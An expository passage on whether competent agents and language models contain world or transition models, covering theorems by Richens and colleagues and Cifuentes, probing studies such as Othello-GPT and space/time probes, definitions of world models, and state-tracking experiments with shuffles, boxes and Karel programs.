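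Training after pretraining may change how a model handles its own text. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct answers that it and four other models had written to 20 prompts, and measured the entropy of its predictions, which is low when the model concentrates its probability on a few tokens. Entropy was substantially lower on its own answers. The pretrained version, before Meta trained it to follow instructions, had nearly the same entropy on its own text as on the others'. So the pretrained model mostly doesn't separate its own tokens from anyone else's, which is the condition under which Ortega and colleagues expect self-delusion. The instruction-trained model does separate them, but lower entropy isn't the correction Ortega and colleagues call for, since a model could also become more certain by taking its own statements as evidence.

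### When a competent agent must have a transition model

The trial-and-error learner in Sutton's maze reached the goal efficiently without a transition model, so skill at a single task doesn't require one. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, argued more generally in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behavior can come from reacting to it directly. But Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that agents able to reach a wide enough range of goals must contain a world model. They explicitly use the term in its reinforcement-learning sense, as an approximation of P(s′ | s, a) rather than a representation of the state alone.

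The theorem has four assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Its transition probabilities never change, and from every state some sequence of actions can lead to every other.
- The agent sees the state completely. Its policy takes a goal and the history so far and returns one action, with no randomness.
- Goals consist of conditions that must hold now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can string several conditions together in order, and can offer alternatives joined by "or". The depth n of a goal is the number of conditions in its longest sequence.
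- For every goal up to depth n, the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. The number δ is its failure rate. If the best possible agent would reach a goal half the time, an agent with δ = 0.2 has to reach it at least 40% of the time.

The assumptions do not mention how the agent learned or what is inside it. From them, Richens and colleagues show that anyone who can put goals to the agent and watch its first action can compute an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with

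|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

This improves on the good regulator theorem of Conant and Ashby (1970), which people sometimes cite for the same purpose. Richens and colleagues object that a policy which takes the same action in every state could satisfy that theorem, so the theorem doesn't show that the agent has information about how its environment works.

### Extracting the model with either-or goals

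The proof uses a goal with two alternatives, built so that the agent's first action shows which one it is pursuing. Take the slippery floor, where moving up leads to the cell above with probability 0.8, and suppose we want to recover that number from an agent's behavior. We give it this goal:

The agent's goal is to start by moving either up or down, then go to the test cell and try to move up from it ten times. If it started by moving up, it must land in the cell above at most k times. If it started by moving down, it must land there more than k times.

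The agent has no time limit for returning to the test cell between tries, and it can always get back eventually. Success therefore depends only on how many of the ten moves work, which follows a binomial distribution. With k = 7, the first alternative succeeds 32% of the time and the second 68%, so a perfect agent starts by moving down. With k = 8, the first succeeds 62% of the time, so the agent starts by moving up. We try each value of k, find that the switch comes at 8, and divide by 10 to get 0.8. Repeating this for every combination of state, action and next state gives the whole transition model.

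An imperfect agent may switch in the wrong place, but only when the alternatives are about equally good. With δ = 0.5, the agent in this example could switch at 8 or at 9, because at k = 8 the worse option still succeeds more than half as often as the better one. With δ = 0.2, it has to switch at 8, like the perfect agent.

More tries give a more precise estimate. A goal with N tries has a depth of 2N + 1. Take a transition with P = 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.2. With 25 tries (depth 51), the bound is √(0.5 / (50 × 0.8)), or about 0.112, so the estimate has to lie between 0.39 and 0.61. With 100 tries (depth 201), the bound is √(0.5 / (200 × 0.8)), or about 0.056, so the estimate has to lie between 0.44 and 0.56.

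Greater depth can make up for an agent's unreliability. An agent with δ = 0.9, which might reach goals only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, gives the same bound at depth 401 as the agent with δ = 0.2 does at depth 51. The bound is weak for rare events. If P = 0.01, the bound at depth 201 is 0.011, so the estimate could be zero, and an agent could meet the standard without any information about that transition. When every move has only one possible outcome, as in Sutton's maze, the bound is zero and the recovered model is exact.

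Competence of this kind also rules out the error in the doctors' notes. Suppose an agent had learned the figure of 86% and had to treat 100 new patients whose severity it can't see, choosing as its goal either that at most 78 recover or that more than 78 do. It would choose more than 78. At the true rate of 70%, that goal succeeds about 3% of the time and the other about 97%. To do well across such goals, an agent must have the right probabilities for the outcomes of its own actions, whatever the frequencies in its training text.

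### Agents that only look one step ahead

However, Richens and colleagues also studied myopic agents, whose goals are all about the state right after their next action. They proved that the policy of a myopic agent places no limit on the transition probabilities, even if the agent is optimal for every such goal.

Suppose that pressing either of two buttons turns on a lamp with probability p. Either choice is optimal whether p is 0.1 or 0.9, so nobody could work out p from the agent's choices. In general, any pattern of choices would be optimal in some environment where all actions have the same effects, so choices alone never rule out any value of p. A myopic agent only needs to find the action most likely to bring about each result, not how likely it is to do so. Like the finished Q table in Sutton's maze, it can rank actions without being able to predict what they lead to.

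This theorem is about goals, and a model that writes one token at a time may still be pursuing a result many steps away. Token-by-token prediction is therefore not a reason to apply the theorem to language models. Pretraining has no goals in this sense, so neither theorem applies to it directly. The theorems apply once someone gives the model a goal and lets it act.

### The experiments

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the extraction procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible results. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random moves, with ten agents for each amount, and queried them with goals of increasing depth. For agents trained on 10,000 steps, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.066 at a maximum goal depth of 10 and 0.031 at 600. For agents trained on 500 steps,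 it was 0.171 and 0.155, so deeper goals helped little when the agent hadn't learned much.

Every agent failed completely on some goals, which breaks the assumption that the failure rate holds for every goal. The procedure still worked because the agents did well on average. This matters in practice, since no real system succeeds at every goal of a given depth.

But the agents in this experiment already had transition models. Each one estimated transition probabilities from its random moves and used them to plan. The procedure had access only to the agent's choices, so the experiment confirms that it's possible to recover a model from behavior when the agent has one. The claim that agents trained without a model develop one rests entirely on the proof.

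### Random choices and hidden states

Language models break two of the theorem's assumptions because they usually sample their tokens at random and don't see the full state of the world. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, but doing so has a drawback.

The result applies to agents that choose at random only if their failure rate is below one half. At exactly one half, an agent could meet the standard by flipping a coin on every either-or goal, so its choices would be uninformative. The bound is also looser for such agents. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.2, Cifuentes's formula gives 0.21 at depth 51 and 0.09 at depth 201, compared with 0.112 and 0.056 for an agent without randomness.

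Cifuentes also made the theorem apply to agents with a much narrower range of abilities, though they still need to handle long goals. He did this by using goals with only two alternatives. The original goals have a great many, because they include every order in which the successes and failures could come. For example, suppose we ask an agent to get either one success or three failures in a row, and then ask it to get either one success or four failures in a row. If an ideal agent chooses the failures the first time and the success the second time, the probability of success must lie between 0.276 and 0.318.

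Surprisingly, the extension to hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, so that it could never find out where it is. Cifuentes gives two reasons. The goals refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve a goal without any sign that it has done so. There is also no time limit, so an agent that moves at random will eventually return to the test state. The agent needs information only for its first action, when it commits to one of the alternatives.

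Cifuentes points out that the result fails if the goals refer to what the agent can observe, because an agent whose observations are always the same can then be optimal without any information about the transitions. He adds that a penalty for taking a long time might also make the result false. Most goals that people give a language model are of these kinds. For example, a user who asks for a working program will judge it by results they can see and will want it within a reasonable time.

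### Information in a policy and a usable model

The theorem establishes that an agent's policy contains the information in a transition model, but not that the agent can use that information to predict anything. A huge table listing the right first action for every goal, state and history would satisfy all the assumptions, and an observer could extract the transition probabilities by looking up its answers to either-or goals. But the table has no part that takes a state and an action and returns the next state, and it can't evaluate a plan before carrying it out. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem proves that the policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it, for example in planning.

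A defender of the theorem can reply that nobody could build such a table. The number of possible goals grows so quickly with depth that any real system would have to compute its answers, and the most efficient way might be to store the transition probabilities and use them. That seems likely to me for an agent that handles deep and unfamiliar goals, but it is an argument about what training tends to find, which the proof doesn't cover. The argument gives researchers a reason to look for a transition model inside capable agents, though they would still have to find one.

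The theorem doesn't cover narrow competence, like that of Sutton's trial-and-error learner. A language model that passes professional exams or fixes software bugs is competent at a much wider range of tasks, but its scores on them are not failure rates on either-or goals that take 25 or 100 tries to complete. The result is also conditional. Someone convinced that language models are general agents can conclude that they have transition models, while someone convinced that they have none can conclude that they aren't general agents, so only measurement can decide between the two views.

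Ordinary tasks also require less of an agent than the theorem does. In an either-or goal, the agent's first action commits it to one option before it has tried anything, so it needs to know the probabilities in advance. A model debugging a program can run it, read the error message and try something else. It may often succeed this way even if it predicts the result of each step badly, because the error messages let it correct its mistakes. Success that depends on repeated attempts is therefore weaker evidence of a transition model than success on the first attempt.

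Conversation also violates the assumption that the agent can always return to an earlier state. Once a user has read a message, the model can't undo that. It can't make the same remark to the same listener 25 times from the same starting point and count the replies, so the extraction procedure can't be used. The theorem is easier to apply to a machine the model can reset, such as a terminal, than to the people it talks to, whose reactions were Sutton's example in the interview.

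## World states read from network activations

The theorems don't establish whether any particular network has a transition model, and many researchers have looked for evidence inside the networks. A network turns each input token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and recalculates the list at every layer until the last layer produces a prediction. The best-known evidence that networks have world models comes from experiments that recover a fact about the situation, such as the position of the pieces in a board game, from these activations.

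### How a probe works

The usual tool is a *probe*, a small function that predicts the fact from the network's activations. A researcher runs the network on thousands of texts for which she already knows the right answers, records the activations at one layer, and trains the probe to predict the answers from them. The network itself doesn't change. She then tests the probe on texts she held back from training.

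The simplest probe is linear. For each possible answer, it multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, then picks the answer with the highest score. If a network has 512 activations per token and the question has three possible answers, the probe has 512 × 3 = 1,536 weights. A nonlinear probe has a layer of artificial neurons between the activations and the scores, which lets it compute things that no weighted sum can.

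In his 2024 talk *Language Models as World Models*, the MIT computer scientist Jacob Andreas explained why the probe should be simple. A powerful probe could learn to work out the situation from the text, and we would learn nothing about the network from its success. If a linear probe succeeds, the network has already worked out the situation and the probe only translates the network's representation of it.

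A probe's accuracy means little without a simple baseline. In one experiment Andreas described, language models from around 2019 processed instructions for pouring and mixing colored liquids, and a linear probe recovered the exact contents of a beaker from their activations about 75% of the time. Assuming that no beaker ever changes gives the right answer 63% of the time, so the probe gained only about 12 points. Andreas also thought the probe had probably found something modest, namely the most recent text about each object and whatever that text implies.

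Another comparison uses a copy of the network with random weights. Its activations still contain information about the input, so a probe can often recover some of the world state from them, and only the improvement over that score can be attributed to training. A researcher can also try to predict the world state by applying a simple function to the raw input. If that does as well as the probe, the network has only preserved information that was already easy to extract from the input.

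Even a probe that beats all of these shows only that the activations contain the information, which may have no effect on the network's output. To test for an effect, the researcher has to change the activations (an *activation edit*) and see whether the output changes too.

### Othello-GPT

Othello is a two-player game on an 8 × 8 board. Black and White take turns placing a disc, which must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own color. The trapped discs then change color. Four discs start in the center, so a game record is a list of up to 60 squares.

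In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT-style network on such lists. It had eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one per square, and learned by predicting the next move, as a language model learns by predicting the next word. Its input contained no board, colors or rules, and nothing to indicate that C4 is next to C5.

They trained one version on four fifths of about 140,000 championship games and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. At every step of games the network hadn't seen, they checked whether its top choice was a legal move. It was illegal 0.01% of the time for the version trained on random games, 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorization, they trained another network on 20 million games that never began with C5, one of the four possible openings. Its error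 rate on games that did begin with C5, a quarter of all possible games, was 0.02%.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly and nonlinear ones did well. A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, got a linear probe to work on the same network by having it classify each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent, rather than to black or white. The table gives the lowest error across layers for each type of probe. The trained network in the table is the random-games version.

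| Probe | Possible answers | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (Li and colleagues) | black, white, empty | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear (Li and colleagues) | black, white, empty | 25.4% | 1.7% |
| Linear (Nanda and colleagues) | mine, yours, empty | 63.0% | 0.4% |

The 63% error rate in the last row is a weak baseline, because answering "empty" every time would be wrong only about 47% of the time. A fairer comparison is guessing the most common state of each square at that point in the game, which Nanda and colleagues found to be wrong 38% of the time.

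The failure of the first linear probe shows what an input-only control would catch. A square is occupied once its token has appeared in the list, so a linear function of the input can tell which squares are empty. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed colors at random would be wrong on half of the occupied squares, which make up 47% of the total, for an error rate of about 23.5%. The linear probe's error rate was 20.4%, only slightly better, so it had found almost nothing about color.

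The change of question helped because a disc's color depends on both whether it belongs to the player to move and which player that is. Let m be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player to move and −1 for one that belongs to the opponent, and let t be +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. The disc is black when m × t is +1 and white when it is −1. If the network stores m and t, a linear probe can read off m but not the disc's color, because no weighted sum of m and t gives their product. A nonlinear probe can compute the product, which is probably how Li and colleagues' probe succeeded.

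In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objected that the nonlinear probe could have worked out the board itself from a compressed copy of the moves. A nonlinear probe did badly on the untrained network, even though its activations carried some information about the moves, which weakens the objection. But training might have produced a tidier copy of the moves, so the objection stood until Nanda and colleagues published their linear probe. Mitchell later changed her mind about the encoding, after she and some collaborators tried and failed to disprove the finding.

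Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the Othello experiment with seven kinds of language model, including LLaMA-2 and Mistral, and reported up to 99% accuracy with a method that needs no labeled boards. They trained the models on Othello, so the result is evidence of what such networks can learn from lists of moves, not of what they learn from ordinary text.

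### Editing the board

Suppose it is Black's turn, and one row has an empty square at C4, a white disc at D4 and a black disc at E4. Black can play C4 because that traps D4. If D4 were black, C4 would be legal only if it trapped a white disc in another line. Li and colleagues made this kind of change inside the network, without changing the list of moves in the input. They ran the network on a partial game and adjusted the activations for the latest move until the nonlinear probe classified a chosen square as a different color. They repeated the adjustment in five successive layers because later layers also draw on unedited activations from earlier in the game.

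To score an edit, they counted the legal moves on the altered board, took that many of the network's top predictions, and added the number of illegal moves among them to the number of legal moves missing. In 1,000 cases with positions that can occur in a real game, the edited network averaged 0.12 errors. Without an edit, the network averaged 2.68 errors when judged against the altered board. Each illegal prediction counts as two errors because it takes the place of a legal move, so the edited network made about one wrong prediction in every 17 cases.

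Li and colleagues also tested the edit on 1,000 positions that no sequence of legal moves can produce. The network averaged 0.06 errors with the edit and 2.59 without it. This is the more persuasive result because the network can't have relied on a memorized game.

Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by adding a single vector at each layer, in the direction that their linear probe associated with "mine", "yours" or "empty". Flipping a disc this way left 0.10 errors on average, and erasing one left 0.02, compared with about 2.7 in each case without the edit.

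The encoded board only partly explains the network's moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board, and more often toward the end. By then most of the squares are full, and simpler rules may be enough to identify the legal moves. Edits to the encoded board after move 30 still changed the predictions as expected, with 0.11 errors against 1.99. The researchers concluded that the network probably has several ways to reach the same answer.

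### Places and dates

Othello-GPT was trained only on Othello games. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for similar representations in Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, which were trained on ordinary text. They gave each model a headline or the name of a place, person or work, then trained linear probes on the last token's activations to predict latitude and longitude for places and dates for the rest.

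The table gives results for the largest model. R² is the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The last two columns instead give the share of other items that the probe places closer to an item's true position than it places the item itself. A perfect probe scores 0 and random guessing scores 0.5.

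| Names | Number | R² | Error, normal test | Error, whole region or period left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 39,585 | 0.91 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| Places in the US | 29,997 | 0.86 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.36 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.84 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, movies and books | 31,321 | 0.89 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
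| News headlines | 28,389 | 0.75 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

Nonlinear probes did at most slightly better than linear ones, and the probes worked better on larger models. Gurnee and Tegmark also compressed the activations before probing, which reduced the number of probe weights by a factor of 100 to 1,000. The smaller probes could still put places and dates in roughly the right order, but they needed more weights to give actual coordinates.

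The last column tests another explanation for a high R², that the model stores only which country a place is in. The probe could learn the coordinates of central France in training and give them to every place in France, even if the model had no map. So Gurnee and Tegmark left one country at a time out of training and tested the probe on it. The error more than doubled but stayed well below random. The probe generally put the missing country in the right direction from the others but at the wrong distance. They took this as weak evidence that the model has its own map and the probe memorizes how to convert it to latitude and longitude, but said a hierarchy of regions might explain the result instead. The evidence for dates is stronger, since leaving out a whole century or decade made little difference.

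Their evidence that the model uses this information is weaker. They found single neurons in the smallest model that track place or date, and fixed the value of one date neuron while the model completed sentences of the form "[title] by [author] was written in 19". Changing the value changed the predicted decade for all three works they tried, a song, a movie and a book. They also set a place neuron to zero and looked for the Wikipedia passages where this increased the prediction loss most. In a sentence calling Mount Etna one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe, the loss on "Europe" rose by 1.97, so its probability fell to about a seventh of its original value. But they chose these passages because the effect was largest there, so the passages don't show how much the model relies on the neuron in general.

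Gary Marcus, a psychologist and frequent critic of language models, objected in *muddles about models* that correlating with location is not the same as representing it, and that no competent person would put dozens of cities in the middle of the Atlantic. The probe did misplace cities this way, though the error could come from the probe rather than the model. He also said researchers already knew that some geography can be recovered from text. Gurnee and Tegmark cite that earlier work, which covered a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations.

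### Newer probes on ordinary language models

*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) re-examines the release dates and US places with a more flexible probe. It looks for functions of the date that a linear probe can read, rather than predicting the date as a single number, and finds several in layer 16 of the smallest Llama 2 model. The dates therefore seem to lie along a curve in the activations, not a straight line.

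*Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (2026) comes closer to the Othello design because it has both an untrained baseline and activation edits. Its probes look for relations between the things a text describes, such as how objects are arranged in space. The researchers trained the probes on formulaic sentences and tested them on more natural descriptions in English, French, Italian and Spanish. The probes did far better than chance and far better than probes on an untrained network. Pushing the activations along the probe's directions raised or lowered the probability of the correct word, most strongly in the middle layers, so the encoding affects the output. This effect is still weaker than the Othello result, where the edits changed the network's whole list of moves to fit a different board.

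In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), the prompt lists the stops of a random walk on a hidden grid, and the model must name the node two steps to the right of another. The researchers use a probe to find the part of the activations that encodes the grid. They then compare the damage from deleting this part with the damage from deleting a random part of the same size, both with and without worked examples in the prompt. They conclude that the examples elicit the use of the grid, which suggests that a model can encode a layout without relying on it. They stress that their comparison rules out only general damage, since deleting some other useful part of the activations might do as much harm.

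### When a state encoding counts as a world model

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, turned this practice into a definition. Let w be a situation in the world and α(w) the input that the network receives about it. Let f be the part of the network that turns the input into activations, and φ(w) a simplified description of the situation. The network contains a world model if there is a simple function g such that

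g(f(α(w))) = φ(w)

In their example, w is a living room, α(w) is the picture from a robot vacuum cleaner's camera, and φ(w) is the robot's position on a floor plan. The function g is the probe. Both g and φ must be simple, and in practice the equation only needs to hold approximately.

They add conditions to exclude trivial cases:

- *Learned.* No equally simple function of the input gives the same description. Otherwise the network has done no work.
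- *Emergent.* No equally simple function of the output gives it either. A network trained to label reviews as positive or negative would obviously encode whether a review is positive.
- *Causal.* Some aspect of the output depends on the encoded description.

For the causal condition, they use a 2017 network that predicted the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the review was favorable. The network wrote negative reviews when researchers fixed that neuron at zero and positive ones when they fixed it at one.

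Othello-GPT satisfies all of these conditions. A linear probe reads the board, a linear function of the moves gives only the empty squares, a list of legal moves doesn't give the board in any simple way, and editing the represented board changes the predictions. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg doubt that the place and date probes satisfy the learned condition. Simple counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear map of the world, so a network may not have had to do much to get one. But strictly, the input in those experiments was a name, not word counts, so the model must have stored the location during training, even if the training text made that easy.

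Dyna's lookup table is a world model under Sutton's definition but not under this one, because the program's input already gives the cell. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg also say that a program that predicted every tic-tac-toe board from a stored table would have no model of the game. Conversely, a network can satisfy their definition without being able to predict what any action would do. They deliberately left out the effects of actions and called a joint account of states, actions and results an important extension.

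### Maps, orreries and simulators

In a 2024 blog post, Andreas ranked models by the questions they can be used to answer. Mitchell summarizes the ranking in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*. The lowest-ranked model is a lookup table of memorized answers. Next is a map of the solar system, which shows which planet is closest to the Sun. An orrery, a mechanical model whose planets move, can also show where Mercury and Earth will be tomorrow. A simulator that computes gravity can predict how Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were 5% heavier.

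In the maze notation, a map gives the state s, and an orrery gives P(s′ | s). Turning an orrery's crank shows how the planets move, but not what would happen if you pushed Mars. Predicting the effect of an action, P(s′ | s, a), requires something like a simulator.

The place and date probes find unusually static maps. Rome has the same latitude no matter what anyone does, so the question of an action's effect does not arise. Mitchell also classes them as maps. She compares a language model's ability to keep track of who is doing what in a story to an orrery, and when she wrote she had seen little evidence of detailed causal simulators. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg describe their definition as a version of Andreas's map. The field's vocabulary does not make these differences clear. *World Models* (2026), a survey, reports that "world model" still has no accepted definition and recommends a separate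 term for models that forecast future states conditioned on actions.

### An edit is not an action

In the Othello edits, the researchers changed a disc from white to black and checked that the network's predicted moves fit the new board. The network responded correctly to this counterfactual state, but the researchers supplied the state themselves. The experiment didn't require the network to work out how an action would change the board under the rules of the game.

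Sutton's trial-and-error learner would pass the same test. If someone changed its record of which cell it was in, it would choose the move that suits the new cell. Its policy depends on the state, but it has no transition model. Li and colleagues' edits to two versions of Othello-GPT likewise show that the encoded board affects the choice of moves. In the version trained on random games, the squares that affected each prediction were almost always those that made the move legal. In the version trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect of a network that imitates strategic players.

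Li and colleagues scored only the next move after an edit. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) sets a harder test, in which a single edit must produce the whole intended sequence of later states and the result must differ from what random or wrongly aimed edits produce.

One can also test whether Othello-GPT predicts the effect of a move, without editing its activations, by giving it the same partial game with a different last move and using the probe to read the board again. The network probably does well on this test, since its top choice could hardly be legal 99.99% of the time if it ignored the effect of the last move. But varying the move provides evidence that neither a probe's accuracy on recorded games nor a successful edit can replace.

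## How networks change their state encoding when an action occurs

Suppose that Othello-GPT passes that test, and the probe finds the correct new board whenever the last move changes. The network could have started from the previous board and changed only the discs that the move flips, as a human player does. Or it could have worked out the whole board from the list of moves, without using the previous board.

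In the notation of the maze, *updating* computes sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, aₜ), applying the same rule T at every step. *Recomputing* computes sₜ₊₁ = F(a₀, …, aₜ), and F need not contain T. For example, if you start with $100, deposit $50 and withdraw $30, you can update your balance to $150 and then $120, or you can subtract everything that went out from everything that went in. The second method gives the final balance without calculating the balance after each transaction. A part of a network that computed T would be the closest internal counterpart of Sutton's transition model.

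### Too few layers to update step by step

Language models are transformers, networks that process the tokens of a text in parallel. At each layer, the activations for one token can use those for earlier tokens only from the layer below. If the activations for the tenth move of a game hold the finished board at layer 6, those for the eleventh move can't use it until layer 7, and those for the twelfth can't use that result until layer 8. Othello-GPT has only eight layers, too few to update the board this way through a game of up to 60 moves. A reader commenting on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report on reverse-engineering the network, concluded that by the time the network can use a finished earlier board, the current board is finished too.

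Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied finite-state automata, which are machines with a fixed number of states and a rule that gives the next state for each input. They proved that a transformer can reproduce any such machine on T inputs with a number of layers that grows only as log T, and that a constant number is enough for many machines. Networks they trained in the standard way converged on these shortcuts, which use fewer layers than there are steps. So a network can have the right state after every action without a reusable transition rule.

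A network that recomputes the state can still answer "what if" questions, because a user can add a different action to the end of the list. The shortage of layers applies only to a single pass through the network. A model that writes down the state after each action can read it on later passes and update it one step at a time.

### Combining shuffles before applying them

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, looked for the method that trained networks use to track a row of objects as it is shuffled. The networks are given a series of shuffles and must give the final order. Each shuffle is a string of digits that gives the new position of each object. Starting from ABCDE, the shuffle 42315 sends the first object to position 4 and the fourth to position 1, which gives DBCAE. The shuffle 12534 then sends the third object to position 5, the fourth to 3 and the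 fifth to 4, which gives DBAEC.

Now add two more shuffles, 21345, which swaps the first two objects, and 12354, which swaps the last two. Updating step by step gives BDAEC and then BDACE. But a network can also combine the shuffles in pairs before it applies them to anything:

- 42315 followed by 12534 is the single shuffle 32514.
- 21345 followed by 12354 is the single shuffle 21354.
- 32514 followed by 21354 is the single shuffle 31425, which turns ABCDE into BDACE.

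This calculation gives the same answer but never produces BDAEC, the order after three shuffles. Each layer can double the length of the block, so seven layers are enough for 100 shuffles, whereas updating the order one shuffle at a time would take about 100 layers.

Li, Guo and Andreas generated a million sequences of 100 shuffles for rows of three objects and another million for rows of five, and trained GPT-2 and Pythia networks to give the order after every shuffle. Some networks started from random weights and others were pretrained on ordinary text. The researchers then tested whether the networks update the order one shuffle at a time or combine blocks of shuffles. First, they used probes to find the layer at which the correct order first appears for sequences of each length. Each extra layer should solve sequences one shuffle longer if the network updates step by step, and twice as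 long if it combines blocks. Second, they changed the first shuffle in the input, put back the original activations for the opening part of the sequence at one layer, and measured how far this restored the original answer. Both tests matched the pattern for combining blocks, and neither gave evidence of step-by-step updating.

Some of the networks also used a shortcut, first working out whether the shuffles added up to an odd or even number of swaps. This is easy to compute, since any shuffle can be made from a series of swaps. The shuffle 42315 takes one swap and 12534 takes two, so the total is odd, which rules out half of the 120 possible orders of five objects. These networks computed odd or even in the early layers and the rest by combining blocks. They generally did worse on longer sequences than the networks without the shortcut, and both kinds failed abruptly beyond a certain length.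 In some cases, two networks learned different methods only because they saw the training examples in a different order.

The intermediate results in these networks are unusual because they encode the effects of actions rather than states. A block such as 21354 gives the final order for any starting order, so it is a small transition model for two actions at once. This is better evidence than a board probe that activations can encode what actions do. However, the networks learned this encoding because Li, Guo and Andreas trained them on the correct order after every shuffle, which ordinary text rarely supplies. These results don't show whether language models use the same method for situations described in natural language.

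### Boxes in pretrained models

The evidence from pretrained models is less favorable. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models short texts about seven numbered boxes. Each text lists what is in each box, describes changes such as putting a watch into Box 1 or removing a jar from Box 2, and ends with "Box 1 contains the". They mostly studied CodeLlama-13B and checked some results on Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-2-2B.

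If a model updated the boxes as it read, its activations at the end of the text should hold the contents of all seven. Tang and colleagues trained linear probes to find which box each object was in. For objects that the text mentioned, the probes were right less than 30% of the time, against about 12% for guessing. Probes that only had to tell whether an object was in the box in question were right nearly 90% of the time, against 50% for guessing. If the model worked through the changes to that one box layer by layer, the box's earlier contents should appear in earlier layers, but the researchers found that they did not. The model seems to collect the relevant facts all at once, after the text names the box.

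The model handles removals with what Tang and colleagues call a remove tag, a signal in the activations for the object's name that makes the model less likely to produce that name later. The tag suppresses the object in every box, not only the one the text mentions. This never causes an error in the original test, because each object exists only once. So the researchers wrote 300 texts for each of three cases in which the tag should cause errors. The table gives the share of answers in which the model wrongly left the object out.

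| What the text describes | Correct result | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a hat from Box 0 when the hat is in Box 3 | The hat stays in Box 3 | 84% | 49% |
| Removing a pill from Box 0 when Box 3 also has a pill | Box 3 keeps its pill | 56% | 27% |
| Removing a peach from Box 1, then putting it in Box 0 | The peach is in Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the tag brought the object back in 59% to 74% of the failures in the first two cases, confirming that the tag was the main cause. It worked less well in the third case, where the model also has to get the order of the two instructions right.

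Removing a hat from Box 0 has an effect only if the hat is there. The remove tag depends on the instruction's wording, not on the box's contents, so CodeLlama got most of the ordinary cases right without anything like a transition function T(s, a). Llama's better results suggest that larger models depend less on the tag. The models in this experiment date from 2023 and 2024 and had to answer without any written reasoning.

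Tang and colleagues suspect that their results differ from those for shuffles because the box texts name every object, so a model can look up the answer. The classification in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) supports this. It ranks state-tracking tasks from those with records that never change, through those with instructions that write a definite value, to those with unrestricted updates. Most box instructions seem to be of the middle kind, whereas shuffling five objects needs unrestricted updates because each shuffle's effect on an object depends on where the previous shuffles left it.

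### Local rules in Othello

In Othello, a network can't simply look up a disc's color, because the color depends on every later move that flipped the disc. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* presents evidence that the network computes its board from many separate rules, each for a small part of the board. In one rule, traced through the first two layers, a move at A4 counts as evidence that B4, C4 and D4 belong to the player who just moved, if B4 and C4 already have discs. This is often right, since a disc at D4 could have trapped the two in between. When it is wrong, later layers correct the error, and the encoded board can change back and forth between layers before it settles.

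The network also seems to choose moves by recognizing patterns. The researchers counted 1,036 arrangements of discs that make some move legal, and found 610 neurons that almost perfectly detect a group of arrangements for a particular move. Disabling one of these neurons in the middle layers lowered the probability of its move by 1.5% on average. Disabling one in the last layer raised the probability by 15%, so the neurons there suppress moves.

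The researchers say they can't rule out a single compact algorithm operating alongside the rules. A reader's comment questions the contrast between an algorithm and a set of rules, because an ordinary program for finding legal moves also performs a long series of local checks. If those checks ran in parallel, the algorithm would be hard to recognize from them.

A set of separate rules can meet Sutton's standard, since Dyna's lookup table is even more fragmented. The traced rule maps an action and part of the state to part of the next state, so it is a fragment of a transition model. But it is reliable only in combination with other rules, and the network can't look another move ahead by applying the rules to the board it has computed.

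### Programs as sequences of actions

In a computer program, every instruction is an action with an exact effect. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, trained a transformer from scratch on 500,000 random programs in Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around an 8 × 8 grid, turns, and picks up or puts down markers. Each program had six to ten instructions. Before each program, the text gave five starting grids and the grids that the program turned them into, but not the grids in between. By the end of training, 92.4% of the programs the network wrote for new pairs of grids were correct.

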